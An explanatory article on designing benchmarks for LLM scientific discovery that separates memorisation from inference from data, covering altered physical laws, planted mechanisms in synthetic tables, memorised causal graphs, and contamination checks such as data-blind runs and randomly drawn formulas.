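To measure how much an alteration lowers performance, the tester also needs to test the original law under the same conditions. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides 44 pairs of simulated environments for this comparison. One environment in each pair has the original law and the other has an altered version, but both have the same inputs, input ranges, outputs and experimental constraints.

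Twenty pairs start from historical laws such as Boyle's, Ohm's and Kepler's. The other 24 start from relations in 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the training cutoffs that the models' developers report. These newer relations range in subject from the swimming speed of microorganisms to the selling price of a fermented chemical.

One of the recent relations shows how the alteration works. It gives the temperature at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its crystal structure, as a function of the pressure P in gigapascals:

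T = 533 + 2.4 · P, for P between 36 and 124

The altered version replaces P with 36 + (P − 36)² / 88. This expression equals P at 36 and 124, the two ends of the range, so the two laws agree there. They differ in between. At a pressure of 80, the original law gives 725 kelvin and the altered law gives about 672. A model that takes readings only at the two ends can't distinguish between the laws.

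Each of nine models attempted every task three times under each of three conditions:

- no data, which makes it a data-blind run
- fixed data, consisting of four readings that the benchmark chose
- self-chosen experiments, in which the model proposes readings one step at a time and stops once it reports enough confidence in one hypothesis

There are also two kinds of task. In "discovery", the model has to find the formula without being given any candidates. In "identification", the prompt contains both the original and the altered formula, and the model has to work out which one the simulator uses.

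The scoring has a weak and a strict standard. A submitted formula passes the weak standard if its predictions fall within a set tolerance on every hidden test input. To pass the strict standard, it must also match the planted expression exactly.

For discovery with fixed data, the paper's text reports average strict scores of 58.6% on the original historical laws and 0% on altered versions. For recent relations, the scores are 21.3% and 8.9%. The nine models' scores in the results table average somewhat less, at 52.4% and 0% for historical laws and 17.0% and 8.6% for recent ones, but they also fall when the laws are altered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge of a familiar law hurts performance once the law has changed.

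Memory helps on the originals. Without data, the nine models averaged 30% on historical originals by the strict standard, more than half their score with four readings. On recent originals, every model scored zero without data.

Choosing recent papers doesn't completely remove prior knowledge, though. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, predicted 23.6% of the recent originals within tolerance without seeing any readings, and none of the altered ones. New relations often follow from old theory, and one of the 24 applies the standard equations for reflection from a thin film. A model is unlikely to have read a formula published after its training cutoff, but a good physicist might still derive it.

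### GPT-6 Astra and the strict standard

On altered laws, even the best model scores low when an exact match is required, but the same runs score much higher when answers within tolerance count. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results in discovery, with the share of runs within tolerance first and the share with an exact match second.

| Condition | Historical, original | Historical, altered | Recent, original | Recent, altered |
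| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No data | 56.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 0% | 23.6% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Fixed data | 100% / 66.7% | 20.0% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 41.7% / 9.7% |
| Self-chosen experiments | 100% / 63.3% | 95.0% / 1.7% | 100% / 19.4% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments, it predicted the altered historical laws within tolerance in 95% of runs but matched the planted expression in only 1.7%, or one run in 60. Zhao and colleagues checked that the original laws fail the prediction test in the altered environments, so GPT-6 Astra did not submit the textbook law in at least 95% of these runs. Instead, it usually fitted the altered behavior with a formula that predicts well but has a different form from the planted one. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physically motivated form.

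The strict standard is also very demanding in the identification tasks, where the prompt includes the planted formula. On recent altered laws with self-chosen experiments, GPT-6 Astra was within tolerance in 95.8% of these runs but had an exact match in only 44.4%. The model didn't have to think of the formula, so it seems to have missed exact matches for another reason, perhaps rounding or rewriting. Its 16.7% exact-match rate in discovery therefore looks less poor when compared with 44.4% rather than 100%.

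Weaker models often did worse when they chose their own experiments than when they were given fixed data. GPT-5.6 Terra's strict score on recent original laws, for example, fell from 20.8% to 6.9%. Some of the failed runs may reflect procedure, because a run counts as failed if the model stops before reporting enough confidence. A model's explanations are also a poor guide to whether it found the law. On recent altered laws, a language-model judge gave GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations 0.815 out of 1 in a condition where Terra matched 1.4% of the laws.

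### Longer laws need more data

SciGame's altered laws are harder to find than the originals, so a misleading prior may not fully explain the drop from 52.4% to 0% on historical laws. The period of a pendulum is normally proportional to the square root of its length and doesn't depend on its mass. For the altered pendulum, the paper lists a dependence on mass to the power 0.25, a further power of 1.2, and a term in which length and mass interact. The experiments it recommends for telling the original and altered laws apart suggest that these changes apply together.

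Imagine a careful analyst who has never heard of pendulums and receives four readings. The inputs are length L, mass m and release angle θ, so a natural first attempt is

T = k · Lᵃ · mᵇ · θᶜ

This formula has four unknown constants, and four exact readings are normally just enough to fix them. The fitted formula then passes through every reading, so no data are left to reveal the interaction term. An analyst with no misleading prior would therefore still score zero by the strict standard. Four readings reveal more about laws with only one or two inputs, but in general the 0% score is close to what one should expect from any method. By contrast, a model that remembers the square root in the original pendulum law only has to check it against the readings.

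NewtonBench contains direct evidence that complexity alone can produce a steep drop. Zheng and colleagues ran the conventional search program PySR, which has no memory of physics, on the altered laws for the speed of sound. It recovered 83.3% of the easy ones, 25.0% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

Comparing the historical laws with the recent ones doesn't resolve the problem. If familiar priors cause the drop in performance, altering the famous historical laws should lower it more than altering the obscure recent ones, and it does. However, the historical laws were changed in different ways from the recent ones, which mostly had one or two inputs transformed. The larger drop could come from the historical laws being altered more heavily.

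More data narrows the gap. GPT-6 Astra predicted recent altered laws within tolerance in 41.7% of runs with four preset readings, 65.3% with eight, and 98.6% when it could take unlimited readings. This fits both explanations, because more evidence is needed both to overturn a strong prior and to identify a longer formula.

The identification tasks give a cleaner answer. Since the prompt supplies both formulas, the model doesn't have to find the form of either, and one reading at a point where they disagree is enough to choose between them. These are the shares within tolerance for six of the nine models on historical laws:

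| Model | Original, four readings | Altered, four readings | Altered, no data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 95.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 45.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96.7% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7% | 40.0% | 0% |

Without data, these models almost never chose the altered law. Given four readings, the strongest models switched to it completely. The weaker models still failed on roughly half of the altered laws, although they did well on the originals. This is the best evidence in SciGame that a prior can impair a model's performance, but it is not quite conclusive, because the altered formulas are longer and an error in evaluating or copying one would also count as a failure. For the strongest models, there is no sign that the familiar law prevents them from choosing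 a different one when the readings clearly favour it.

### Matching the difficulty

A tester can remove much of the confound by choosing alterations that don't change the law's length. NewtonBench, for example, replaces r² with r³ in Coulomb's law and an arcsine with an arccosine in Snell's law. Under its rules, alterations should make a law more complex, but a few of its easy laws are shorter than the originals, such as a gravity law that drops one of the masses. Laws of equal length can still differ in difficulty. An exponent of 1.5 is harder to spot by mental arithmetic than an exponent of 3, as GPT-4.1's failure suggests.

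Swapping laws between settings would match the difficulty more exactly. The gravitational force between two masses is proportional to m₁ · m₂ / r², and the magnetic force between two parallel wires is proportional to I₁ · I₂ / r, where I₁ and I₂ are the currents. A tester could generate one table for each setting with its proper law and another with the exponent of r taken from the other law. Each formula would then appear once in its familiar setting and once in a setting where recall would give the wrong exponent. If the input values are also the same, a method that ignores the variable names should do no better on the proper pairs than on the swapped ones. Consistently worse results on the swapped pairs would be hard to attribute to the formulas' complexity.

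SciGame's pairing controls the task description, the inputs and their ranges, and the number of readings. It doesn't control the length of the law or how many readings are needed to identify it. Its readings also have no random error apart from rounding to the instrument's resolution, so one well-chosen measurement can refute a textbook law, and sticking to that law is then plainly a mistake. When readings are noisy, a strong preference for an established law is often reasonable, and SciGame can't test whether a model gives such a law the right weight.

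### Models that see altered physics everywhere

A model can also make the opposite error and report a new law where the old one holds. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed twelve models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and gave them no research task. Fourteen rooms each had one altered law. In one of them, two balls float upwards when they are close together. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did. With an explicit task and a clue, GPT-6 Astra reached 28.6%.

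Those scores are weak evidence of how strongly a remembered law influences the models, because the models had to notice that something was odd before they could study it. Many of GPT-6 Astra's reports were also correct but incomplete. In one, the model established that the red balls it tested attract each other but didn't work out how the attraction depends on distance.

The fifteenth room is more relevant because its physics was ordinary. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. One model pushed a ball that was already moving and concluded that a grey floor tile had lower friction.

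A benchmark that contains only altered laws can't detect whether a model is simply avoiding textbook formulas. NewtonBench's prompts all include a warning that the laws may differ from the textbook versions, and in its tasks they always do, so avoiding those formulas doesn't lower a model's score. SciGame uses the same warning but also includes unaltered laws, which a model with this habit would tend to get wrong.

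## Planting patterns in realistic tables

Many datasets are tables of people, purchases or patients. Researchers usually search these for patterns such as thresholds, interactions or causal graphs, and rarely for a compact formula. A threshold might be that customers become more likely to leave once they have bought nothing for 47 days. An interaction might be a discount that works only on new customers. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A tester can plant these patterns in much the same way as a formula.

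Prior knowledge is harder to keep out of such tables. It is much easier to guess that missed payments predict loan default than to guess the invented term in a reaction rate. A language model can list plausible hypotheses from realistic column names alone, before it is given any rows.

### Two early benchmarks

*DISCOVERYBENCH* (2024) includes 903 synthetic tasks in 48 domains. A language model invented each domain (ancient architecture, for example), a hypothesis about it, and the columns needed to test the hypothesis. It also wrote a line of code that computes the target column from the others. The developers ran this code to fill the table, then added noise, deleted some values and added distractor columns unrelated to the hypothesis. Without feedback on their score and a chance to try again, agents built on GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama-3 scored about 6 to 14 out of 100.

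The benchmark's other 264 tasks come from published studies. For these, the developers asked the models to guess the finding from only the dataset description and the research question. Llama-3 scored almost as well without the data (11.5) as with it in the simplest set-up (12.1), which shows why planted patterns are useful. GPT-4o scored zero without the data, but only because it declined to guess. The developers did not run this check on the synthetic tasks, although a language model had written those hypotheses too.

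*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the tester finer control over difficulty. Its synthetic datasets cover college admission, shoe sales, voting, personality and marine ecosystems. Each observation is a short text with an outcome, so the model must first work out which features matter. Under the simplest admission rule, students with an A in maths are admitted and everyone else is rejected. To make the task harder, the developers flip some outcomes at random, add irrelevant facts, plant more features, or nest conditions up to four deep.

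The score is the share of planted features found, multiplied by how accurately the method describes their effects. A method that finds three of four features and describes their effects with an average accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.8% in the simplest case. Its score fell to 38.8% with deeply nested conditions, 40.0% with noise and 38.3% with distractors.

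Liu and colleagues also did a data-blind run, in which the models wrote hypotheses from the task description alone. On the simplest datasets, all four models scored above 50% for college admission and shoe sales but below 20% for voting and personality. How the data were generated may explain part of this difference. For some tasks the program draws the weight of each feature at random, so a remark about tax cuts can count towards either party. The admissions rule rewards good grades, which is much easier to guess from common sense.

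The score also has no penalty for wrong hypotheses. A model that lists every factor an admissions office might consider will find many of the planted ones.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues inverted the admission rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. Inverting a rule doesn't make it longer, which avoids the main confound in SciGame's altered laws. Three of the four models still found the simple inverted rules, but average scores on the complex ones fell below 15%. A misleading prior therefore seems to do most harm when the pattern is hard to see in the data.

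### How OpenHypBench builds a table

*Searching for What Matters*, by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduced the OpenHypBench benchmark in October 2026. The method under test receives a large table and the name of an outcome column, but no research question, and has to find as many mechanisms as it can. There are 15 tasks, three each from census data, e-commerce, education, finance and health. Together they contain 351 planted mechanisms, or about 23 per task, and each table has 53 to 65 visible columns.

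The developers build each task as follows:

1. They take a public dataset, such as records of credit-card customers, and keep the column names, the data types and the distribution of values in each column. They discard the real relationships between columns.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes new mechanisms from the column names and the outcome, without seeing any rows.
3. The developers turn each usable mechanism into a small causal graph and merge these graphs into one structural causal model.
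4. They generate between 1 million and 10 million rows from the model. The method under test receives the rows, and only the evaluator keeps the model.

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, that compute its value from its direct causes and a random term:

Vⱼ = fⱼ( direct causes of Vⱼ, εⱼ )

A small model of customers leaving a shop might have three variables. The program draws the account's age from its real distribution, then computes the days since the last purchase from that age plus some noise. The customer leaves with probability 0.20, or 0.26 if the last purchase was more than 47 days ago. The program solves the equations in causal order because it computes each effect from its causes.

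The mechanisms in OpenHypBench take seven forms:

| Form | What the developers plant | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | an effect that starts once a variable passes a certain value | 30 |
| Non-monotone | an effect strongest at both extremes, or in a middle band | 47 |
| Derived feature | an effect of a ratio, product or difference of columns | 50 |
| Interaction reversal | an effect whose direction depends on another variable | 71 |
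| Subgroup | an effect that exists only under some condition | 57 |
| Simpson's reversal | an overall association opposite to the one within each group | 47 |
| Mediation | an effect that passes through an intermediate variable | 49 |

The tables also contain decoy variables. A decoy correlates with a real cause because the two share an upstream cause, but it has no effect on the outcome. In the shop example, loyalty points might depend on account age, as the days since the last purchase do. Points would then correlate with leaving without influencing it. Other columns, called null variables, are independent of the causes.

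Decoys expose methods that only look for correlations. They could also expose guessing if the tester gave them names that suggest a causal effect. For example, a column called "complaints filed" that has no effect on leaving would mislead a model that relies on names. The developers define decoys only by their position in the causal graph, so their names may or may not suggest an effect.

A table with realistic columns can still be unrealistic as a whole, because the new model may leave out relationships in the real data, such as one between age and income. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) objects that controlled synthetic settings simplify real observations, and draws its own 300 tasks from published papers and empirical datasets. But an LLM can recall published findings instead of inferring them from the data, as Llama-3's score without data illustrates.

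### Testing a hypothesis by intervention

A table can be misleading even when it has millions of rows. Suppose a coupon cuts the share of new customers who leave from 50% to 40%, and the share of old customers who leave from 10% to 5%. The shop sends most of its coupons to new customers, so 90% of coupon holders are new, compared with 10% of other customers. As a result, 36.5% of coupon holders leave, compared with 14% of the others. The coupon looks harmful even though it helps both groups, an example of Simpson's reversal.

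The evaluator can measure the real effect because it has the equations. It gives every simulated customer a coupon, recomputes whatever depends on having one, and then repeats the calculation with no coupons. All the other equations stay the same. The effect is

τ = E[ Y | do(T = t₁), c ] − E[ Y | do(T = t₀), c ]

Here Y is the outcome, T is the variable being changed, and c is any condition in the hypothesis, such as "new customers only". The notation do(T = t) means that the evaluator sets T to t instead of selecting rows where T equals t. If half of all customers are new, 22.5% leave when everybody has a coupon and 30% leave when nobody does. The true effect is −7.5 percentage points, but the raw comparison gives +22.5.

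OpenHypBench uses 60,000 paired samples to test each hypothesis. To count as correct, a hypothesis must have the right variables, shape, direction and condition, and normally an effect size within 10% of the measured one. For the coupon, a claimed reduction of 6.75 to 8.25 points would pass.

This procedure can identify true statements that nobody wrote down in advance. A correct hypothesis that matches none of the 351 planted mechanisms still counts towards precision, the proportion of a method's hypotheses that are correct, but not towards the share of planted mechanisms found. The procedure also rejects statements that are true in the real world but false in the generated table, so a method gets no credit for general knowledge that contradicts the planted model.

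### What the methods found

The benchmark's developers also built the method that scored best, HypAgent. In each round, a language model proposes six directions to investigate, and a program checks which one explains the most remaining variation in a sample. The model then runs code on the full table to turn that direction into a precise hypothesis. Before the next round, the program subtracts the variation that the accepted hypotheses explain, so that strong effects don't keep hiding weaker ones.

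All the methods with a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The F1 score in the table combines precision and the share found, and is high only when both are high.

| Method | Precision | Share found | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code, running its own analyses | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Language model with a ranking of useful columns | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
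| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| PC, a standard causal-discovery program | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PC's score of zero is weak evidence about whether a semantics-free search could find these patterns, because PC infers which variables have arrows between them and does not return the conditions and effect sizes that the evaluator requires. A fairer comparison would be a program that searched thresholds, pairs of columns and subgroups, and estimated the size of each effect. The paper includes a simpler program that searches subgroups defined by a single column, which reached an F1 of 0.05.

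HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of these cases (69%), it found a relevant variable but described the effect incorrectly, with the wrong form in 87 and the wrong effect size in 32. In the other 53, it did not find the variable. Thresholds, subgroup effects and Simpson's reversals were especially difficult for all methods.

HypAgent used the data. When the developers removed the step that refines each hypothesis against the full table, its F1 fell by 0.34, to about 0.15. In a separate experiment with 50 columns and 20 planted mechanisms, its F1 rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with 10 million, an improvement that a method working only from the column names would not show.

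### An answer key that a model could guess

It is unclear how much the column names helped the methods under test. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked for mechanisms that are "plausible in the supplied domain" and given the column names, the outcome and the required form, but no rows. Apart from the required form, this is very close to the prompt for a data-blind run. The planted mechanisms are a selection of one model's guesses, and the methods under test used another model from the same family. LSR-Synth has a similar weakness because GPT-4o invented its new terms, but column names such as income and missed payments suggest far more than the concentration of an unnamed chemical.

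The paper reports no data-blind baseline. The closest is the language model without code, which still received 1,000 rows and a summary of each column's distribution. It found a third of the planted mechanisms, which is surprisingly many for so little data. If 27% of one half of the customers leave and 33% of the other half, the true effect is six percentage points, but the difference measured in a sample of 1,000 rows has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Even an exact calculation from such a sample would come within 10% of the true effect only about one time in six, and this model had to estimate the effect from reading the rows, without running code.

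Larger effects are easier to measure, so some of its successes may come from the data in the rows. But a model could also have guessed an effect size close to the one Claude Opus 4.8 proposed.

Derived features were among the easiest mechanisms to find, and the stronger methods recovered between 58% and 84% of them. A table with 60 columns allows 3,540 ratios of two columns, which is a lot for a blind search to test against noise, but a language model that sees the column names "debt" and "income" will propose their ratio immediately. Recovering these features is therefore weaker evidence that a method infers from the data. Derived features may also have had stronger effects, which would make them easier to find without help from the names.

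A tester could keep the realistic names and reduce this problem by drawing the variables, direction and size of each effect at random. Some of the resulting mechanisms would look odd, such as higher income raising the risk of default. These are useful because a model is unlikely to propose them without evidence. Changing only the rows is not enough once a benchmark is public. *Searching for What Matters* recommends planting new mechanisms with new parameters for future tests.

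### Causal graphs that models have memorised

When the hidden truth is a causal graph, researchers have usually tested methods on a few standard graphs. One of them, Asia, has eight variables and links smoking and a visit to Asia to lung disease and its symptoms. These graphs have appeared in papers and software tutorials for decades.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether language models such as GPT-4 already know these causal graphs. They gave the models only a graph's name and a list of its variables, without any data, and asked for all the arrows. The answers had a perfect F1 score of 1.00 for Asia and two other small graphs, Cancer and Earthquake, but scored between 0.36 and 0.49 for three larger graphs.

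A model can answer perfectly from a list of variables without having memorised the graph, because anybody can guess that smoking causes lung cancer. A harder version of the test supplied only the graph's name. The answers for Cancer and Earthquake again included every variable and arrow, which is difficult to explain without memory. Asia scored zero for its arrows in that version.

Memorisation also varies from graph to graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano, a small model, to write out several standard graphs from their names. Its version of Asia was almost perfect, but one of the others shared only two of its 15 arrows with the real graph and another shared none. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the names of six datasets and the titles of their papers. It named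 all 11 variables of Sachs, a widely used graph of proteins in a cell, but no more than four in any of the others. Batool and colleagues therefore report their Sachs results separately, and add that a low score can't rule out earlier exposure to a dataset.

Srivastava and colleagues argue for replacing the standard graphs with new ones from recent scientific papers. Using a wholly fictional graph would also prevent recall, but it would not show whether a model can help scientists, who usually work with both familiar and new variables. The researchers collected four graphs that experts drew after 2021, one on Alzheimer's disease, two on aspects of COVID-19, and one on bus delays in Sweden. Where the original measurements were unavailable, they generated data from the graph. All four graphs scored zero in the memory test with a full list of variables.

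Another prompting method, which builds the graph variable by variable, reached an F1 of 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph, still without data, so that zero does not mean that the models lacked useful knowledge of these subjects. The table compares this method with statistical programs and with a combination in which PC starts from the language model's graph.

| Graph | Language model, no data | Best statistical program | PC with the model's graph |
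| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, lungs | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On the three smaller graphs, combining the data with prior knowledge did better than using either alone, so each contributed something. No approach worked on the graph of COVID-19 complications, which has 63 variables and 138 arrows. Models released in late 2026 may well have trained on all four graphs, and Srivastava and colleagues recommend making new graphs from each year's papers.

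*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a way to generate many new graphs. A program draws a random graph and labels it with real concepts, such as virus, fever and fatigue, from a database of causal claims found on the web. The whole graph can't have been in a model's training data, but the individual links can still be there, because the program chooses the labels to fit the arrows.

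### Meaningful, neutral or misleading column names

Testing whether a method can combine knowledge with data requires meaningful column names. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* keeps them for this reason, since a language model cannot apply its knowledge to variables called X₁ and X₂. But with meaningful names, a model may be able to answer some of the questions without the data. Leaving out the column descriptions does not solve this, because the names themselves can carry strong clues, as *DMCD* (2026) points out.

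Renaming a table's variables can hide where the table comes from without hiding what the variables mean. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) disguised the variable names in many standard graphs, which made the graphs much harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how much the names revealed about the causal links. For Alarm, a medical graph, the disguised names scored 4 out of 10, the same as the originals. These ratings are a model's opinion, but they illustrate that disguised names can prevent a model from recalling a particular graph while still letting it use its prior knowledge of the domain.

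Neutral names remove most of that prior. The tester can name the columns x₁, x₂ and so on, or use unrelated words. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) used animals, colours and atoms, and the accuracy of methods with a language model mostly fell. In a realistic table, the tester also needs to disguise the values. A column of whole numbers from 18 to 90 is probably age whatever its label, and a category called "divorced" identifies marital status. Rescaling the numbers and replacing the categories with codes removes most of these clues, but the planted thresholds have to be rescaled to match.

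Testers can use misleading column names to detect answers that came from the names rather than the data. The simplest approach is to swap the names of two columns with similar values, such as two amounts of money. If income drives the outcome in the planted model and the tester swaps the labels "income" and "rent", a method that infers from the data will report an effect of "rent", while one that relies on the names will still report "income". Swapping the names of age and a yes-or-no column would make the mislabelling obvious to the LLM.

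Exchanging labels leaves every number in the table unchanged, so the planted pattern is exactly as strong as before. Testers can rarely keep the difficulty this constant when they alter a physical law. As with altered laws, they should leave some tables with their original labels.

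## Checking what the model can answer without the data

Swapped labels and altered laws can reveal, after a test, that an answer came from memory. Before the test, a tester also wants some assurance that the model can't produce the planted formula without the data. Testers can almost never prove that the formula is absent from the model's training data, because most developers keep that data secret and a formula can be written in so many ways that a search can easily miss it. A model can also guess a formula it has never read, so choosing recently published laws, as SciGame did, doesn't rule out a correct answer produced without the data.

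A tester can still establish something weaker but useful by showing that the model doesn't produce the formula when asked repeatedly without data, or by drawing the formula at random so that nobody could have predicted it.

### Searching the training text

A few developers publish their training text, and researchers have built search engines for it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of web text so that anyone can count how often an exact string occurs. To check a benchmark question, they cut it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculate

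η = pieces found in the text / all pieces

A question counts as clean if its η is below 20% and dirty if its η is 80% or more. Non-trivial contamination was found in 12 of the 24 benchmarks checked.

This method suits long questions better than formulas. The LSR-Synth reaction formula with the invented saturating term takes only 34 characters in Python:

-k\*A\*\*2 + k_z\*A\*\*2/(1 + beta\*A\*\*4)

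That is too short to fill a single piece. A search for the whole string would miss the same formula written in LaTeX or with c instead of A for the concentration.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence if the same search finds things known to be there. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, needed names that the Pythia language models had never encountered. Those models were trained only on the Pile, a public text collection. They had another model invent names of people, companies and products, then searched the Pile for a sample of real and invented names. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. Some invented names therefore did occur, which is a risk with anything a language model invents to sound plausible. A tester who plants formulas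 could similarly search for textbook formulas in each notation before searching for the planted ones.

Searches for exact strings also miss rewordings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training items that match a benchmark question in content but not in wording. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and had a language model check the closest matches. In the training data of an open model, Olmo 3, they found such duplicates for every problem in one programming benchmark and 76% of those in another. When they applied the filters that developers normally use against contamination, the best one removed 6.5% of the duplicates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another open model family, acknowledges that its filter will not find paraphrased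 or translated items.

Filters also work only where developers apply them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter aimed mainly at midtraining, a late stage of training on selected text, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic benchmark's test set word for word in the data for a later stage. The developers have since corrected this. Finding a planted formula in the training text is therefore a good reason to drop it, but not finding it is only a weak reason to keep it.

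### Asking a language model whether a formula is new

When the training text is not public, a tester can ask a language model whether a formula is novel, as *LLM-SRBench* did with GPT-4o. Recent studies of language models as judges of novelty have had discouraging results, though they used research ideas and questions rather than formulas.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the novelty of ideas from conference papers whose originality human reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. They also included ideas written by a language model. In some comparisons, the judge changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when told that reviewers had found one idea novel but not the other. Giving the judge related papers to read, or more time to reason, helped little.

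The errors also tend toward overrating novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that language models rated model-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to the questions that real papers had pursued, whereas human experts preferred the papers' questions. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports a strong bias against the verdict "not novel". A judge with this bias would approve formulas that are already known.

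A formula can be absent from the literature and still be an obvious guess, like a growth law with a power of 0.33, so even a reliable judgment of novelty doesn't show that a model couldn't guess the formula without the data. Asking the judge for the closest published formula and its source is more useful, because the tester can look up the source and discard the planted formula if it matches the published one. The tester learns little if the judge doesn't name a formula.

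### Repeated data-blind runs

A data-blind run tests what the model can produce without the data, and it works even when the model's training data is secret. The prompt should match the real test, including the variables' units and ranges, with only the data rows removed. In a 2025 check of this kind, most LSR-Synth problems went unsolved, though each was attempted only a few times.

The number of attempts matters a lot. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate per attempt that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

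p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Data-blind attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a rate of 0.3%, a method that calls the model 1,000 times per problem would have a 95% chance of guessing the right structure at least once. The optimiser would then fit the constants, and the method would appear to have discovered the formula. Keeping this chance below about 10% requires a rate no higher than one in 10,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 attempts per formula, all of which must fail.

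Data-blind runs can also miss some of the model's knowledge. A model asked for "the standard formula" will give the textbook version, but a search method's prompts request something different from the previous candidates, so the data-blind prompt should include the method's own instructions. Some models decline to guess, as GPT-4o did on *DISCOVERYBENCH*, and a refusal gets the same score as ignorance. A few rows of data may also rule out the textbook law and lead the model to recall a rarer published one that it would not have written otherwise.

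The result applies only to the model tested, so a tester has to repeat the check for each new model. Discarding formulas based on one model's result can also make a comparison unfair. If a tester removes every formula that model A can guess and then compares A with model B, A has little useful prior knowledge of the remaining problems, but B may have some.

Early success can suggest memorisation, and it takes less work to check than a data-blind run. *SR-Scientist* (2025) raises the possibility of memorisation in *LLM-SRBench* because nearly 50% of the problems reached a small error after the first iteration. But a flexible first guess with well-fitted constants could also reach a small error, so a data-blind run is still needed to tell whether the model can produce the structure without the data.

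### Drawing the formula at random

A random draw gives a stronger guarantee without running the model. Suppose a tester lists M different formulas and, after the model's training has ended, draws one with equal probability. If the model makes k different guesses without seeing the data, the chance that one of them is the drawn formula is at most k/M. This holds even if the training data contain the entire list, because the list doesn't reveal which formula the tester will draw.

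For example, let each formula use three of eight available variables. The program applies one of six functions to each variable and joins the results with two arithmetic operations:

y = ( f(xᵢ) ∘ g(xⱼ) ) ∘ h(xₖ)

There are 56 ways to choose the variables, 6³ = 216 ways to choose the functions, and 4² = 16 ways to choose the operations. The total is

56 × 216 × 16 = 193,536

A guess made without the data succeeds about once in 193,536 attempts (17.6 bits), which is about as likely as correctly predicting 17 or 18 coin tosses in a row.

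The number of distinct forms is smaller because some of these forms are duplicates. If every term has a fitted coefficient, subtracting a term is the same as adding it with a negative coefficient. The 16 pairs of operations then reduce to nine, which leaves 108,864 forms, or 16.7 bits. If the reciprocal is one of the six functions, more forms are duplicates, because multiplying by 1/x is the same as dividing by x.

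Duplicates also make some formulas more likely than others. A sum of three terms has four spellings in the original list (++, +−, −+ and −−), so it comes up four times as often as a product of three terms. A model could exploit this by guessing a sum, which would be right with probability 4/193,536, or one in 48,384. The tester can avoid this by removing the duplicates before drawing a formula. Even without that correction, the chance of at least one correct guess in 1,000 would be only about 2%.

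The calculation should count only the choices that remain hidden. If the problem description reveals which three variables matter, the factor of 56 no longer applies and 3,456 forms remain. If the tester rejects formulas that look implausible or have no real values, M is the number left after the rejections. A published recipe can also leave few formulas to choose from. The chemistry recipe behind LSR-Synth allows 70, so somebody who knew it would have a 1 in 70 chance of guessing the right one.

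The guarantee covers only the whole formula. A model that guesses "multiply" for the first operation is right a quarter of the time, so a score that gives partial credit can be well above zero without any data. A small M also doesn't make the problem hard for a program that has the data. If each fit takes a hundredth of a second, a program could try all 193,536 forms in about 32 minutes. Success would then show that the method used the data, but not that it needed a language model.

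### The memory audit in SciLaws-Bench

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues released *SciLaws-Bench*, a benchmark of 118 problems in six disciplines that includes the altered research laws they tested on fourteen models. It adds data-blind runs to compare what models recall with what they recover from data. The second half of the benchmark has no simulators, and models look for formulas that fit real data.

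The audit tested whether models could write the published formula that best fits the real data. The fourteen models received the name, symbol, unit, description and typical range of every variable, but no data and no reference to the source paper. Each model wrote the standard formula as a Python function five times. If at least three of the five had the right structure, the formula counted as recalled for that model.

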